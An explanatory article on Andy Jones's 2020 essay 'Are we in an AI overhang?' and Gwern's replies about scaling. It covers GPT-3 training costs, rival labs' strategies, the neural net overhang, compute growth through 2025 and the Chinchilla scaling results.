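# Gwern's 2020 comments on "Are we in an AI overhang?" and how they held up

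## GPT-3 and Andy Jones's argument that far larger models were affordable

*Are we in an AI overhang?* is a short essay by Andy Jones on whether AI developers could already afford systems far more powerful than any they had built. Jones posted it on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI, on July 27, 2020, two months after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3. He argued that the largest technology companies had the money for models 100 to 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 and might start on them within months. In the comments, Gwern Branwen agreed about the money but predicted that OpenAI's rivals would not spend it, because they did not believe in scaling.

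Slashdot's *Are We in an AI Overhang?* (2020), which brought the essay's opening to a wider audience a day later, describes Jones as a machine learning researcher in London. Gwern Branwen, usually called Gwern, is the pen name of an independent writer whose essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* treats GPT-3 as evidence that neural networks gain new abilities as they grow.

### GPT-3, training compute and scaling laws

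A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, usually a word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve these predictions. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) points out that this is over 100 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had almost the same design as GPT-2 and differed mostly by being larger. GPT-3 could do a new task from a written instruction or a few examples, with no further training. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 71.2% after seeing some examples. The best earlier system in the paper's comparison scored 68.0%, even though it had been trained specially for the task and could consult documents.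 By mid-July, people with access to OpenAI's invitation-only service were publishing what the programmer Simon Willison, in *18th July 2020* (2020), called "ridiculously cool demos".

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training a model like GPT-3 takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token of training text. Two of the six are used to make the prediction, and four to work out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and Brown and colleagues trained it on 300 billion tokens, so training took 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. Researchers often quote such totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while GPT-2 took tens.

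OpenAI had a reason to expect that extra compute would improve its models. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (January 2020) trained networks ranging from under a thousand to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to their prediction error. The scaling law for compute is a power law with a small exponent. The error L falls as C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, provided the developer splits it well between model size and data. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the error by about 11%, and a thousand times lowers it by about 29%. These gains are modest but predictable, and GPT-3's error was close to the predicted value after compute had grown by two more orders of magnitude. Nobody had a similar formula for predicting a model's abilities, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in the error might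 hide abrupt changes in what a model can do.

### The overhang and the forecast

Jones took the phrase "hardware overhang" from a post of the previous day, which GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the forum, lists as "Developmental Stages of GPTs" by the user orthonormal. Jones defined an overhang as a state in which people have long been able to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that remakes the economy) but have not done so "because no-one's realised it's possible". When somebody does realise, the resulting system is much more capable than anyone expected. Others call this a compute overhang, because the unused resources are hardware and the money to buy it.

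What Jones claimed about 2020 was a little weaker than the definition. The essay asserts that developers could build a system "orders-of-magnitude more powerful" than existing ones, and leaves open whether that system would be transformative. The forecast was bolder. Jones thought that GPT-3 would set off "100x larger projects at Google, Facebook and the like", and expected the timelines to be "measured in months". (Nine months later Jones conceded that events had fallen well short of this.)

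Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure, very roughly $100 billion in all. Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, was raising $2 billion at a time for a product that Jones considered much further from market. Compared with these sums, Jones argued, spending $1 billion on a model 100 times larger was entirely plausible once executives stopped regarding language models as blue-sky research.

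A commenter asked whether there wasn't at least a 30% chance that Google was right to hold back, because better performance might never justify the cost of the compute. Jones granted the 30% but argued that a 70% chance of being first with a trillion-dollar technology was easily worth a billion dollars. This argument assumes that executives would put the odds near 70%, and the forecast depends far more on that assumption than on the price of chips.

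### What 100 times GPT-3 would cost

The $5 million figure is close to an estimate by Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out computing hardware. In *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, Li calculated that training GPT-3 on a single V100, the Nvidia data-center chip that OpenAI used, would take 355 years at 28 TFLOPS (trillion operations a second). Renting the chip for that long at $1.50 an hour would cost $4.6 million.

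Jones instead explained the figure using the cost of buying chips. A V100 cost about $10,000 and ran at about 30 TFLOPS, so one petaflop/s takes 33 of them, or about $333,000 of hardware. Writing that off over a year comes to a little over $900 a day, which Jones rounded to $1,000 per petaflop/s-day.

Jones then looked for the cheapest hardware on sale and found Nvidia's RTX 2080 Ti, a gaming card that cost $1,000. It reached 125 TFLOPS on its tensor cores, circuits that do only matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a neural network's computing time. Eight cards make a petaflop/s for $8,000, or about $22 a day over a year, though Jones put it at $25. Most of the fortyfold gap comes from the price of the chip, which Jones blamed on Nvidia's monopoly, and the rest comes from counting the tensor cores.

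Multiplying each price by the compute gives the range:

| Model | Petaflop/s-days | At $1,000 each | At $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

Jones did not expect anyone to pay $25. Jones reasoned that if that efficiency were within reach, somebody would have built GPT-3 much sooner, so there must be other bottlenecks and the figure is only a lower bound. There are good grounds for this caution. Li noted that the V100 also has tensor cores, with a theoretical 112 TFLOPS, but that real language models reach at most four times the chip's ordinary 14 TFLOPS.

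The cost of electricity supports the same point. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues used power measurements from OpenAI to estimate that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 354 kilowatt-hours per petaflop/s-day. At an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would have cost $25 per petaflop/s-day, leaving nothing for chips.

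So the left-hand price is more credible, and the argument still holds at that price. A model 100 times GPT-3's size would have cost less than half a percent of what the three companies spent in a year. A model 1,000 times its size would have been harder to justify at $3.6 billion, nearly a tenth of one company's $40 billion. Jones's own estimate for that model was $1 billion, based on rounding the compute down to a million petaflop/s-days. Scaling up the $5 million estimate directly would give $5 billion.

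Later research on training costs adjusts these numbers both up and down but doesn't overturn them. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high as those for owned hardware. But they also estimated that, with experiments and failed attempts included, a project uses 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the cost of GPT-3 and three other models, less than the two-thirds that Jones's guess implies.

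A commenter on the essay brought up repeated training runs, and Gwern replied that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full-size model only once. The GPT-3 paper supports this. A bug had left some test questions in the training data, and Brown and colleagues wrote that the cost of training ruled out retraining the model. A few million dollars was a real constraint at OpenAI, which suggests that its budget was far smaller than Google's.

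The arithmetic is weak because it writes the chips off over a year, which assumes that they spend the whole year on one model. By Jones's count, GPT-3 needed about 500 V100s for a year, so a model 100 times larger needs 50,000. A company that wants it in three months needs 200,000, which cost $2 billion. The chips keep most of their value afterwards, but somebody has to buy them before training starts. Cottier and colleagues found that acquiring the hardware typically costs one to two orders of magnitude more than the share of its value that a training run uses up. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, they estimated these amounts at $800 million and $40 million.

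### What else could get in the way

Jones also considered constraints other than money that might hold a project back, the most concrete of which was chip supply. He estimated that GPT-3's chips came to about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-center sales. A project 100 times larger would then absorb a full quarter's sales, and several companies trying at once could exhaust the supply. Nvidia could raise production, but probably not within months.

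Networking might also take longer than that. Chips that train one model together have to keep exchanging results, and connecting 500,000 V100s is a different problem from connecting 500. Jones admitted not knowing enough about distributed training to judge whether this was a serious obstacle. Engineers could probably design algorithms to get around it, though testing them might take more than a few months.

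Jones had a similar doubt about the length of text a model can handle. GPT-3 takes in 2,048 tokens at a time, or a few pages, and in the standard design the computation needed to read a passage grows with the square of its length. Many fixes looked plausible, but perhaps not within months. Jones also mentioned a possible breakdown of the scaling law at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, but did not settle the question.

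These admissions are in tension with the forecast. If chips, networking and text length could each take longer than months to sort out, then "measured in months" is much more an estimate of when companies might begin than of when they would finish.

Jones was less worried about data. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the amount of training text should grow with roughly the square root of compute to keep a larger model from merely memorizing it. A thousandfold increase in compute would therefore require about 32 times GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, or close to 10 trillion. Jones wrote that the world's 130 million books alone contain more than 10 trillion words, and that books are a small part of what people now write. Someone would still have to collect and digitize the books, but Jones did not expect that to be difficult once a company decided it was useful.

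Commoditization is the risk that many companies build similar models and compete the profit away. Jones thought it was a real danger in the long run, because no patent or copyright protects a trained model the way a patent protects a drug. In the near term, he thought people and old software still did so many jobs that every entrant should find enough to replace.

Jones also estimated the cost of running the finished model. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours to write 100 pages, which is a few cents' worth of electricity. Jones guessed that hardware costs five times as much as power and arrived at 500 pages for a dollar. A thousandfold increase would bring the cost to $2 a page, still very cheap next to a human writer but too expensive to play with freely. This estimate is probably too high if the thousandfold increase is in training compute. Kaplan and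 colleagues found that the best model size grows more slowly than training compute (C), as C^0.73, and the cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size. On their formula, the larger model would have about 155 times as many parameters, and a page would cost around 30 cents.

### Beyond 1,000 times

Beyond that point, Jones describes the essay as "straight-up theorycrafting". The argument from there depends on whether a model trained with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would be clearly better than people at a wide range of paid work, which Jones found plausible. If so, investment would continue until the largest models absorbed a substantial share of world output. That would in theory allow another 1,000-fold increase, at a cost of up to $1 trillion.

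Existing markets could not raise that much for one project, and Jones expected commoditization to stop investment before it reached that level. But transformative AI might create companies worth $100 trillion, or governments might take over the funding. The Apollo program had cost the equivalent of $1 trillion as a share of the economy. In the most extreme scenario, which Jones took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, the model designs better algorithms and chips, and the world economy doubles in four years.

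Alternatively, the thousandfold model may not clearly rival human workers. Spending would then stop growing, progress would slow to the pace of chip improvement in the 2010s, and the result would be what Jones called "HyperGoogle".

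## Gwern's reply: rival labs had the money but not the belief

A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that if large models work so well, Google should already have had one. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, and GPT-2 had already caused a public stir. Google and its sister lab DeepMind "aren't stupid", the commenter wrote, and could have trained such a model in private. The commenter suggested that perhaps they had one and kept quiet for reasons of safety or profit, or that engineers might have to learn to train a 100-billion-parameter model before they can manage one with a trillion.

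Gwern replied that Google had no such model because Google Brain (its in-house deep learning group) and DeepMind did not believe in the scaling hypothesis the way Ilya Sutskever, Dario Amodei and others at OpenAI did. The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple neural networks become generally capable mainly by growing larger and training on more data with more compute. Gwern ruled out secrecy and engineering as explanations.

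### Gwern's account of the three labs

Gwern wrote that Google Brain was "entirely too practical and short-term focused" for expensive speculation. It had built GShard, a translation system with up to 600 billion parameters, but Gwern thought this was mostly because it expected to use something similar in Google Translate. GShard is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, so it needs far less compute than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

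DeepMind had larger ambitions and a different theory. Gwern thought that Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, to require copying the brain "module by module". The modules would be huge and expensive, but researchers would still have to invent and tune each one. Gwern's example of this style was Agent57, a DeepMind program that combines many techniques to play Atari games. When a design scaled, as the board-game program AlphaZero did, DeepMind would spend heavily on it. Otherwise it made small improvements on standard test environments. Gwern guessed that reaching AGI this way would take another decade or two if all went well. DeepMind was in no hurry, because it thought its staff and private code would keep competitors away and Google would keep paying.

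OpenAI had neither that funding nor that headcount, so it made a startup's bet that it knew something others had missed. It expected simple learning algorithms on large, simple networks to become powerful, and the results to attract money for more compute. Gwern thought OpenAI had little to lose, since it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's own methods.

Gwern argued that competitors could copy all this fairly easily, though with a lot of tweaking, and that the compute cost little compared with Waymo or big scientific projects. But they lacked "the courage of their convictions", and were so set in their ways that they wouldn't admit their mistake and try to overtake OpenAI "until it's too late". As evidence, Gwern cited the criticism of every OpenAI release since GPT-1. Gwern expected most people to tweet about why GPT-3 was a dead end rather than write off their own work.

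### What events could contradict

Much of this is an outsider's view of the labs' character, and no evidence could settle whether Google Brain was "too practical". But Gwern also made three claims that events could contradict: that neither Google lab had a hidden model comparable to GPT-3 in July 2020, that DeepMind would not "bet the company" on any single risky project, and that OpenAI's rivals would not make a serious attempt to overtake it in time.

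Gwern had little evidence for the claim about hidden models. An undated footnote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives a rule of thumb that a newly released paper is more than six months behind the best unpublished work. By that rule, the papers available in July 2020 showed what Google could do around the start of the year, before OpenAI had announced GPT-3. Gwern inferred the rest from the labs' tastes.

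The claim about catching up is vaguer. Gwern gave no date and did not say what rivals would be too late for, which could be matching OpenAI's best model, winning its customers or building AGI. The claim is also in tension with the remark that copying OpenAI would be fairly easy. If rivals lack only belief, they should catch up quickly once they have it. They would be too late only if changing their minds took many years or OpenAI's lead kept growing in the meantime.

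Gwern was less certain elsewhere in the thread. Someone asked whether the world would pay for the largest model only once, because its owner could keep building on it. Gwern didn't know whether that would lead to a monopoly, but noted that quite a few groups had trained models larger than GPT-2 after OpenAI announced it. Gwern expected hobbyists to find this harder as models grew, and so suggested waiting to see how many competitors to GPT-3 emerged "over the next year or two".

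Another commenter offered T5 as a counterexample to Gwern's portrait of Google Brain. In 2019 the lab had needed only half a year to build T5, a language model eight times the size of GPT-2, and its researchers had concluded that size was a key component of progress. The commenter would not have been surprised by a trillion-parameter model from Google before the end of 2020. T5 suggests that Google Brain believed in size but took smaller steps than OpenAI, a much milder failing than the one Gwern described.

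Gwern also suggested watching whether organizations beyond "the usual suspects" would start building large models or keep dismissing them. The usual suspects were Microsoft, Nvidia, Salesforce, the Allen Institute, DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook's AI lab and EleutherAI, a volunteer group. This test measures how widely the practice spreads. A giant model from Google would not have counted, because the list includes both labs that Gwern had just described as unbelievers.

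### The longer version in *The Scaling Hypothesis*

Gwern reused the reply in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, often word for word, and has revised the essay several times since, so its passages date from different years. The enlarged reply seems to come from around the end of August 2020, because Gwern describes GPT-3 in it as a quarter of a year old. Gwern also challenges readers to name one new dense model (a model that uses all its parameters on every token) as large as Turing-NLG, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model. In an update dated October 26, 2020, Gwern reports that still nobody had exceeded Turing-NLG, let alone come near GPT-3. Gwern didn't count GShard and similar models, regarding them as hundreds of shallow networks glued together that probably don't learn the same interesting things.

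In the enlarged version, Gwern argues that the limiting factor is now "less hardware than human", and asks whether any organization will treat GPT-3 as "a Sputnik moment". According to Gwern, DeepMind holds a "weak scaling hypothesis", on which researchers must find the right algorithm for each part of the brain before scaling up. Gwern says OpenAI changed from a pure nonprofit into a nonprofit that owns a company because it had no rich patron and needed investors to pay for scaling. Gwern is unsure about Chinese companies but doesn't consider governments serious contenders, because the US military didn't even let its developers use the standard deep learning software.

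Two predictions in the essay seem to conflict. In one passage, Gwern expects further scaling of "100–1000×, trained on a fancy new supercomputer". The passage is undated but probably from early summer 2020, because an adjoining section describes an OpenAI music model from that spring as weeks old. In the introduction, which mentions that outsiders had begun experimenting with GPT-3, Gwern thinks it unlikely that many organizations will change their research philosophies, "much less kick off an 'arms race'".

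Both predictions can come true if OpenAI does the scaling alone, but it would need outside money. Gwern estimated that a hundredfold increase would cost up to a hundredth of the Manhattan Project, or about $280 million in today's dollars, and OpenAI could not afford to train GPT-3 a second time. A rich backer would have to believe in scaling too, based on results that everyone else could also see. The predictions are therefore compatible only if those results convince OpenAI's backers but nobody else.

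The essay contains a good reason to doubt that it would stop. Gwern introduces the enlarged reply with a passage from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one secret of the atomic bomb worth keeping was that it was possible. Scientists who know that a problem has an answer approach it quite differently. OpenAI had given away the same kind of secret by publishing GPT-3. (Next to the question of whether GPT-3 would start an arms race, an editor's note from October 19, 2025 answers "Roughly, yes".)

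Google would also have had to commit hundreds of millions of dollars without knowing what the resulting model could do. Gwern extended OpenAI's scaling law and calculated that a thousand times GPT-3's compute would reduce the prediction error from about 1.73 to about 1.24. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what a model with that error would be able to do, and knew of nobody else who did. An executive could have turned the project down because of that uncertainty rather than a lack of courage.

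### Objections in the thread

One commenter doubted that Google had much use for GPT-3. It was probably far more expensive than whatever Gmail used to suggest text, and the extra accuracy might not be worth much. Google could rent it out through its cloud business, but someone who could approve spending $15 million would first have to believe the market was large. The commenter thought Google was sensibly looking for better designs before paying to enlarge the existing ones.

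Gwern answered that the obvious way to make money was through search and advertising. A language model can turn a web page or an advertisement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and Google could feed these into its existing systems for matching pages and ads to queries. At Google's scale, better embeddings "ought to be worth billions". Another commenter pointed out that Google Search already used BERT, Google's own, much smaller language model. This confirms that the application was real but weakens Gwern's estimate, because GPT-3 would have been worth only the value of its improvement over BERT, minus the cost of running a much larger network. Nobody in the thread estimated either amount.

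When a reader offered to share Gwern's reply on Reddit and Hacker News, someone worried that it might do harm, because it was "essentially a persuasive essay" for competing with OpenAI, which they considered more altruistic than a typical lab. Another participant thought technology executives could easily have the idea themselves, especially now that OpenAI had opened GPT-3 to outside developers, and would have been very surprised if the leaders of Google Brain and DeepMind were not already arguing about it. The moderator who selected Jones's essay for wider circulation had considered a similar risk and judged it small, partly because the essay's view was already fairly common among people in machine learning. Both saw the field differently from Gwern, who thought rival labs did not share this view.

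One commenter compared the labs to carmakers, which could have decided to switch to electric cars at any time in the previous 15 years but had moved very slowly. Gwern agreed. Nobody had seriously doubted that gasoline cars would be replaced, but the change always seemed far enough off that a minor research program was enough. This is the most persuasive version of Gwern's case, because it requires only that the labs were slow to act, not that they made a deep philosophical error. It is also a weaker claim, because slow companies do eventually act.

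### The neural net overhang

Gwern's other main comment in the thread was about running a powerful model after it has been trained. A commenter had wondered whether a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 would be too expensive to run. Gwern replied that GPT-3 had cost millions of dollars to train "but pennies to run", and called this gap the neural net overhang. Gwern wrote that creating a powerful network costs "millions of times" more than running it, so anyone with enough hardware to train a human-level AI already has enough to run a great many copies of it.

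Gwern found this terrifying, but another commenter found it reassuring, because an AI that is so expensive to train cannot quickly retrain itself into something much smarter. Gwern answered that it doesn't need to retrain from scratch. GPT-3 already learns new tasks from its prompt, and adapting a trained network to a related field takes orders of magnitude less compute than training a new one. The owner can also build the network into other systems, or distill it by training a smaller network to imitate it, sometimes at a hundredth of the size or running cost. In a game like Go, the hardware used for training can then search through possible moves, which Gwern estimated would add several hundred points to the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength.

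The next model may also cost less to train. Gwern's example was OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained a second version from scratch with 20% as much training, and it won 98% of its games against the original. OpenAI could not have started with the second version, because it depended on lessons from the first. Asked whether a small model could help train a larger one, Gwern thought it probably could, by giving the larger model richer feedback until it surpassed the small one.

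How large the overhang is can be worked out for GPT-3. Each token that a network generates takes only the two FLOP per parameter needed for a prediction. With 175 billion parameters, that comes to about 3.5 × 10^11 FLOP per token. GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP would therefore generate about 900 billion tokens, or three times as much text as OpenAI trained it on. Whether that makes training "millions of times" more expensive depends on how much running one counts:

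| Amount of running | How many times GPT-3's training compute would cover it |
|---|---|
| One token | 900 billion |
| One page (about 500 tokens) | 1.8 billion |
| 100 pages | 18 million |
| 900 tokens for each of a billion people | 1 |

Gwern's phrase fits if a run means generating about 100 pages. Electricity use gives a similar ratio. Based on Patterson and colleagues' estimate for training and Brown and colleagues' figure for running the model, the energy used to train GPT-3 could generate 100 pages about 3.2 million times.

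The claim about copies also holds up. A cluster that could train GPT-3 in a month could run about 35,000 copies of it, each writing ten tokens a second, if it ran the model as efficiently as it trained it. Chips usually achieve less of their peak speed when generating text than when training, but even a tenfold loss would leave 3,500 copies.

### What running models costs in practice

The table's last row is no longer far-fetched. OpenAI serves around a billion users, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. Research and development had taken a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used $4.1 billion of compute for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion for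 running models.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud spending at $6.8 billion in 2024. Subtracting the $5 billion for research leaves $1.8 billion for running models, between three and four times the cost of the final training runs. In 2025 the total was $16.3 billion, so an even split between research and running models means about $8 billion for each. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research budget, running models cost about ten times as much as those runs. Both multiples are far above a millionth, though they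 are approximate because the inputs come from separate estimates and press reports.

Gwern's ratio still holds despite this, because it compared training with a small amount of use. But it is a poor guide to budgets, because cheap use attracts many users. It also overstates how much hardware is free once training ends. Gwern imagined a developer using the whole cluster to run copies of the new model, but paying customers now compete for that capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand appears to be growing about 10-fold.

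The prediction that models become much cheaper once they exist has held up better. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Distillation is one likely cause, along with better chips and algorithms.

Distillation also weakens Gwern's claim that rivals would be too late. A company that sells access to its best model lets competitors collect the model's answers and train on them. Denain and Wu cited Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. They reasoned that followers who learn from the leaders can skip many experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. That share was 22.6% at MiniMax but only 12.3% at Z.ai, another Chinese follower, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.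 Denain and Wu considered the evidence inconclusive because it covered three companies and had wide margins of error.

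## How fast and how far training compute grew after GPT-3

Nobody announced a model with ten times GPT-3's training compute until March 2023, 32 months after Jones's essay. Developers took about 41 months to pass 100 times GPT-3's compute and 55 to pass 1,000 times. Jones had expected projects at 100 times within months, so he was badly wrong about speed. He was much closer about how far compute would grow, since it did grow a thousandfold and models kept improving past the point where some people in the thread thought the scaling laws would fail.

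### The largest training runs

Until 2022, developers usually published enough about a model for outsiders to work out its training compute. Most leading developers have since stopped, so the later figures are estimates.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives the total compute for Gopher, which DeepMind introduced in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It also lists the number of parameters and training tokens for Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia. Multiplying those two numbers by six FLOP per parameter per token gives that model's compute. The figure for Google's PaLM comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Epoch AI estimated the rest and graded most of its estimates by precision.

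| Model | Announced | Months after July 2020 | Training FLOP | Multiple of GPT-3 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | October 2021 | 15 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 2.7 | Calculated from disclosed size and data |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 17 | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.8 | Disclosed |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 21 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 32 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 67 | Estimate, low precision |
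| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 41 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 160 | Estimate, low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 48 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 120 | Calculated from disclosed size and data |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 55 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1,500 | Estimate, high precision |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 60 | 5 × 10^26 | 1,600 | Estimate |

The date when training compute reached ten times GPT-3's is fairly certain, because Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4 would have to be almost seven times too high to change it. The date for 100 times is less certain. Epoch AI derived Gemini Ultra's figure partly from benchmark scores, and when it tried that method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could put Gemini Ultra at only 72 times GPT-3. But if GPT-4 took one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had already reached 100 times in March 2023. Training compute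 had reached that level by July 2024 at the latest, with Llama 3.1 405B, whose compute can be calculated because Meta published its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

Jones had named Google and Facebook as likely builders of a model 100 times larger. Google was probably the first to build one, and Facebook, by then called Meta, also built one, but both took more than three years.

Google's Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, is missing from the table even though Hoffmann and colleagues list it at 1.7 trillion parameters, almost ten times as many as GPT-3. Like GShard, it is a mixture-of-experts model. In parts of the network, a small router sends each token to one of many sub-networks, called experts, so adding experts raises the parameter count but barely changes the compute per token. If a model with 1.7 trillion parameters uses 1% of them on each token, it needs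 about as much compute per token as a dense model with 17 billion.

### Jones's retraction in 2021

In April 2021 a reader asked Jones whether he had changed his mind. The reader mentioned Switch Transformer's size but pointed out that nobody had publicized a run using close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones replied that the essay now struck him as "shrill" and that "reality has substantially undershot my fears".

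He regretted not having made more concrete predictions, and then made one. He took "measured in months" to mean at most 18 months. He still saw a substantial chance that someone would reveal a model ten times larger within that time, but thought a hundredfold increase very unlikely.

The 18 months ended in January 2022 if counted from the essay, or in October 2022 if counted from Jones's reply. The largest training run disclosed by January was Megatron-Turing NLG, which used 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3. PaLM followed in April with eight times as much, still short of tenfold. GPT-4, the tenfold model, came out five months after the later deadline.

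Jones said his forecast was wrong because he had assumed that his own reaction to GPT-3 was typical. He knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it, even among people he would have expected to. He still believed that AI projects could have vastly larger budgets, but persuading the people who controlled the money was "apparently much harder than I thought". He said he was not unhappy about this.

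### Five times a year

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. At that rate compute grows a hundredfold in 2.9 years and a thousandfold in 4.3. Starting the clock in July 2020 gives this comparison:

| Multiple of GPT-3 | Months at 5x a year | Months it took |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 32 |
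| 100 | 34 | 41 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 55 |

The compute used in the largest known training run grew only about threefold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM, then about sixfold a year from PaLM to Grok 3, which made up for most of the early delay. An observer in early 2022 had good reason to think Jones had been wrong, but three years later there was a run with a thousand times GPT-3's compute.

GPT-3 did not set off faster growth either. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that language models had been catching up with the largest AI systems of other kinds until about mid-2020. After that, the training compute of frontier language models grew more slowly, at about fivefold a year. Jones was writing as the period of faster growth ended, and he expected growth to speed up.

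### The predicted breakdown near 10,000 petaflop/s-days

There was also a technical doubt about how far scaling could go. Kaplan and colleagues had found that two of their own formulas could not both hold indefinitely. In one, prediction error falls as C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, used efficiently. In the other, the error of a model short of data falls as D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens.

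Their recipe for efficient training put most of any extra compute into a larger model, so D grew only as C^0.26. Substituting this into the data formula gives the lowest error possible with that much text, which falls as C^(−0.095 × 0.26), or roughly C^−0.025. The error predicted by the compute formula falls twice as fast, so at some point it must drop below that minimum.

Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, for a model with about a trillion parameters trained on about a trillion tokens of text. They warned that the true value could be ten times higher or lower. They conjectured that the crossing might mark the point where a transformer has learned all the reliable information in text.

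GPT-3 had taken about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, so the crossing was at less than three times its compute. Jones's 100-fold model would have used 36 times the compute at the crossing. Jones listed the problem in his essay but suspected he had misunderstood it. He guessed that the limit came from the 1,024-token passages in the experiments rather than from language itself. A commenter was more worried and thought GPT-3 was already almost at the limit. The commenter still believed a radically larger model was possible, but expected data rather than compute to be the constraint.

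Gwern replied that the crossing was "very vague" and only weak evidence that, for one particular design and dataset, improvement would slow somewhere between 10^4 and 10^6 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve, so Gwern expected any crossover to come at a much higher level of compute. Gwern also suspected that GPT-3's longer context window of 2,048 tokens had raised the crossover point, perhaps beyond the 100- to 1,000-fold increase under discussion.

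### Chinchilla

In March 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that the recipe itself was wrong. They trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their three analyses they fitted the error with this formula, where N is the number of parameters:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the penalty for limited model size, and the last is the penalty for limited data. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can reduce one penalty only by increasing the other. The total is lowest when N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)).

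The fitted α and β are close to each other, so the exponents for model size and data are both near one half. Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods gave 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for model size, against 0.73 in Kaplan and colleagues' earlier paper. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues would increase both about 3.2 times. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that nearly equal exponents also keep the best ratio of data to parameters nearly constant at any scale. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter.

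DeepMind tested this by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text instead of 300 billion. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Its average score on MMLU, an exam-style test of many subjects, was 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher's. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG, which had over seven times as many parameters and took almost 50% more compute to train.

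Hoffmann and colleagues traced much of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters and should shrink as training nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every run and measured the error of shorter runs partway through it, when the learning rate was still too high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules matched to their length, and distorted the estimate of how much text a model needs. Most of the networks Kaplan and colleagues trained were also very small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

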